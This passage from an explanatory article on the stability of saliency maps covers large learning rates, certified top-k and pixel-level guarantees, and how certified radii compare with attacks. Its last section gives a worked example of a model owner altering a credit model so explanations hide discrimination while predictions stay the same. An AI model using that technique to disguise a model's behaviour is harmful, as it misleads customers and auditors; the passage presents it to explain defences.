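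Suppose the error depends on one weight as $\tfrac{c}{2} w^2$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta c)w$. If the curvature $c$ is 50, a learning rate of 0.03 multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, so it approaches the minimum. A learning rate of 0.05 multiplies it by −1.5, so it moves further away. In general, training can settle only where $c$ is below $2/\eta$.

This limits the curvature with respect to the weights, but the stability of a map depends on the curvature with respect to the input pixels. The two are related because each weight multiplies an input. For a single unit $q(wx)$, the second derivative is $q''x^2$ with respect to the weight and $q''w^2$ with respect to the input. Reducing the weight curvature therefore tends to reduce the input curvature, unless the weight grows too much relative to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of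 this for whole networks, but they must assume that a related ratio doesn't fall as the learning rate rises and that training is close to convergence.

The table compares a large learning rate with other methods on Imagenette. Sensitivity is the distance measured in the attacks on gradient maps, from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
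|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. The penalty on the gradient gave the best accuracy but made training about four times slower. The large learning rate was almost as accurate and did not slow training. It reduced the average angle between the original and altered maps from about 36 degrees to about 6 for the ResNet-50.

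The large learning rate also improved accuracy over the one used for ordinary training, so someone who already tunes the learning rate for accuracy may have much of this benefit already. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave larger datasets and pretrained transformers to future work.

Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-50's sensitivity by about two-thirds here, but Levine and colleagues found almost no benefit on MNIST. The two experiments used different networks, attacks and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

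A large learning rate can make gradient maps more stable, but this gain often doesn't carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. The stability of attention maps depends on how unevenly a layer can spread its attention. The softmax turns a score for each patch into an attention weight, and larger differences between the scores make the weights more uneven. With two patches, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and scores of 5 and 0 give 0.993 and 0.007. A large learning rate tends to enlarge the weight matrices that produce these scores, so it can make an attention map less stable.

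Replacing the softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the benefit in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments. They offer this as a test of their explanation rather than a finished solution. It worked well with only some activation functions, and the weights of existing transformers can't be reused after the change.

### Guaranteeing the top-k overlap

A defence that withstands today's attacks may fail against stronger ones. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a stated part of the map, whatever method the attacker uses.

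Levine and colleagues derived such a certificate for a modified version of SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, they give a score of 1 to a fixed share of the pixels with the largest gradients and 0 to the rest. A pixel's final score $s_i$ is its average over all the copies. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $\rho$ the Euclidean length of the largest change the attacker may make, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Pixel $i$ is certain to keep a score at least as high as pixel $j$'s if

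$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_j$$

If the noise is 0.15 and the attacker's limit is 0.03, a pixel with a score of 0.9 will still rank above every pixel that scored 0.81 or less before the attack. The proof works because a small shift of the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so no score can change much.

These comparisons also give a lower limit on the top-k overlap. Suppose the 60 highest-scored pixels are certain to stay ahead of every pixel ranked 140th or lower. Then at least 60 of the top 100 pixels will stay in the top 100. If one of the 60 dropped out, the new top 100 would have to come entirely from the original top 139. Only 39 of those were outside the original top 100, so at least 61 of the original 100 would remain.

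Turning each gradient map into ones and zeros is essential, because the certificates guaranteed almost nothing when Levine and colleagues used the size of the gradients instead. With ones and zeros, a high rank is hard to lose. If 5% of the pixels score 1 in each copy, the average of all the scores is 0.05, so at most 10% of the pixels can average 0.5 or more across the copies. A pixel that ranks in the top 5% in at least half of the copies is therefore in the top 10% overall. With enough copies, it stays there when the attacker's change is very small compared with the noise.

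The scores are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the certificate has to allow for sampling error. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad give an error of up to 0.395 per score at 95% confidence, so one pixel's score would have to exceed another's by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031.

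### Certifying single pixels

An overlap of 60% doesn't tell a doctor which 60% of the highlighted pixels she can rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any saliency method. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a percentage $K$. Rank the pixels of a map by their scores, and label the top $K$% "important" and the rest "unimportant".
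2. Add random noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 to the image, compute a new map, and label its pixels in the same way. Do this for 100 noisy copies.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it would get that label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and as unimportant if it would get that label in more than 75%. This threshold is called $\tau$.
4. Abstain from judging every other pixel, and colour it grey.

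Suppose one pixel ranks in the top half by saliency in 96% of noisy copies, another in 60% and a third in 3%. With $K$ at 50, the method labels the first important, abstains on the second and labels the third unimportant.

The guarantee holds for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

A change of length $R$ to the image can lower a pixel's share of the vote from 75% to 50% at most, so the label still has a majority. The guarantee therefore applies to the majority vote over noisy copies. An ordinary map, computed without noise, can still change when the image is altered.

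A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. Anani and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.1%. With a threshold of 95%, even complete agreement among 100 copies wouldn't be enough to certify a pixel, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would produce complete agreement about 0.6% of the time. In their experiments, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method at that threshold.

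### Which methods keep their maps

Anani and colleagues tested 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. They computed maps both at the input pixels and at the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse maps from that layer to the size of the image. They did not test LRP or CAM (an older relative of Grad-CAM) on the transformer.

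At the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost none, so noise rearranged nearly all their pixels. All methods did better at the last layer, as expected of coarser maps.

The researchers also checked whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a square, computed a map for one of the classes, and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell inside the correct photograph. Pixels scattered at random would score about 25%. With $K$ at 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion scored close to 100%.

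The plain gradient and guided backpropagation were among the most stable methods at the last layer of the convolutional networks, but they located the correct photograph no better than chance. Their maps had nearly the same grid pattern for every image. This is direct evidence that guaranteeing that a map is stable doesn't make it informative.

The location scores can also make a method look better than it is. At the input, the plain gradient scored well on location even though it had hardly any certified pixels, because the score counts only those pixels.

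Anani and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the certified pixels. At the input, the network's confidence fell fastest with RISE and LRP, which supports the view that these methods find pixels the network uses. But at the last layer, confidence also fell steeply when the pixels in the uninformative grid patterns were deleted. Anani and colleagues suggest that removing pixels in a grid damages the picture unnaturally. This long-standing objection to deletion tests also weakens the favourable result for RISE and LRP.

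They conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of stability, location and faithfulness. RISE kept this advantage on the transformer, where Grad-CAM and related methods did worse than on the convolutional networks. However, each RISE map took 6,000 masks, so certifying one photograph with 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 runs of the network. LRP needs only 100 forward and backward passes but did poorly in the test that randomises a network's weights.

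### How the certified radius compares with an attack

The attacks described earlier often allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every one changes by the full amount, the length of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Anani and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. If it is also 0 to 1, such an attack can be about 120 times as long as the certified radius of 0.10. If they added the noise after the usual standardisation, which divides the values by roughly 0.22, the attack has a length of about 54 and the gap is even wider.

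On the scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 values by the smallest step possible in an eight-bit image. Levine and colleagues' limit of 0.03 allows about 58 such changes. A camera or an image compressor can easily alter more values than this.

More noise would increase the radius but soon destroy the picture. With the same 75% threshold, a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, on a scale where the full range from black to white is 1. Anani and colleagues tried radii of up to 0.22, and most methods already had fewer certified pixels as the radius grew.

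Even a small guarantee has some value, because small changes to an input can distort its map. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for changes of length at most 1 in standardised units, or about 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. Changes within this limit, which is only about twice the certified radius, turned the ordinary ResNet-50's gradient maps by an average of 36 degrees.

The certificate also doesn't show that an attack beyond the radius would succeed. Levine and colleagues tested attacks that made larger changes than their certificate covers and found that the maps were more robust than it guarantees.

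### Networks that their owners have altered

All these defences assume that the attacker changes the image, not the network. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lender that alters its credit model to hide that it discriminates. The customer sees an innocent explanation, and the decisions stay the same.

A small example shows why smoothing and certificates don't help. Suppose the logit is $2x_1$, and $x_2$ is a pixel in a grey border that has the value 0.5 in every real image. The owner changes the logit to

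$$2x_1 + 10(x_2 - 0.5)$$

The new term is zero for every real image, so the predictions stay the same. But the gradient is now (2, 10), and the map highlights the border. The function has no curvature, so a curvature penalty would be zero, and there is no corner for softplus to round off. SmoothGrad gives the same map, because the gradient is (2, 10) in every noisy copy. The border pixel therefore ranks first in every copy, and the pixel-level method would certify it as important.

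In 2020, Anders and colleagues proposed a defence against altered networks. It estimates how real images vary and removes the parts of the gradient that point in other directions. In the example, the border never varies, so its score would disappear and the map would highlight $x_1$ again. For photographs, the result depends on how well the defender can estimate which changes keep an image realistic.
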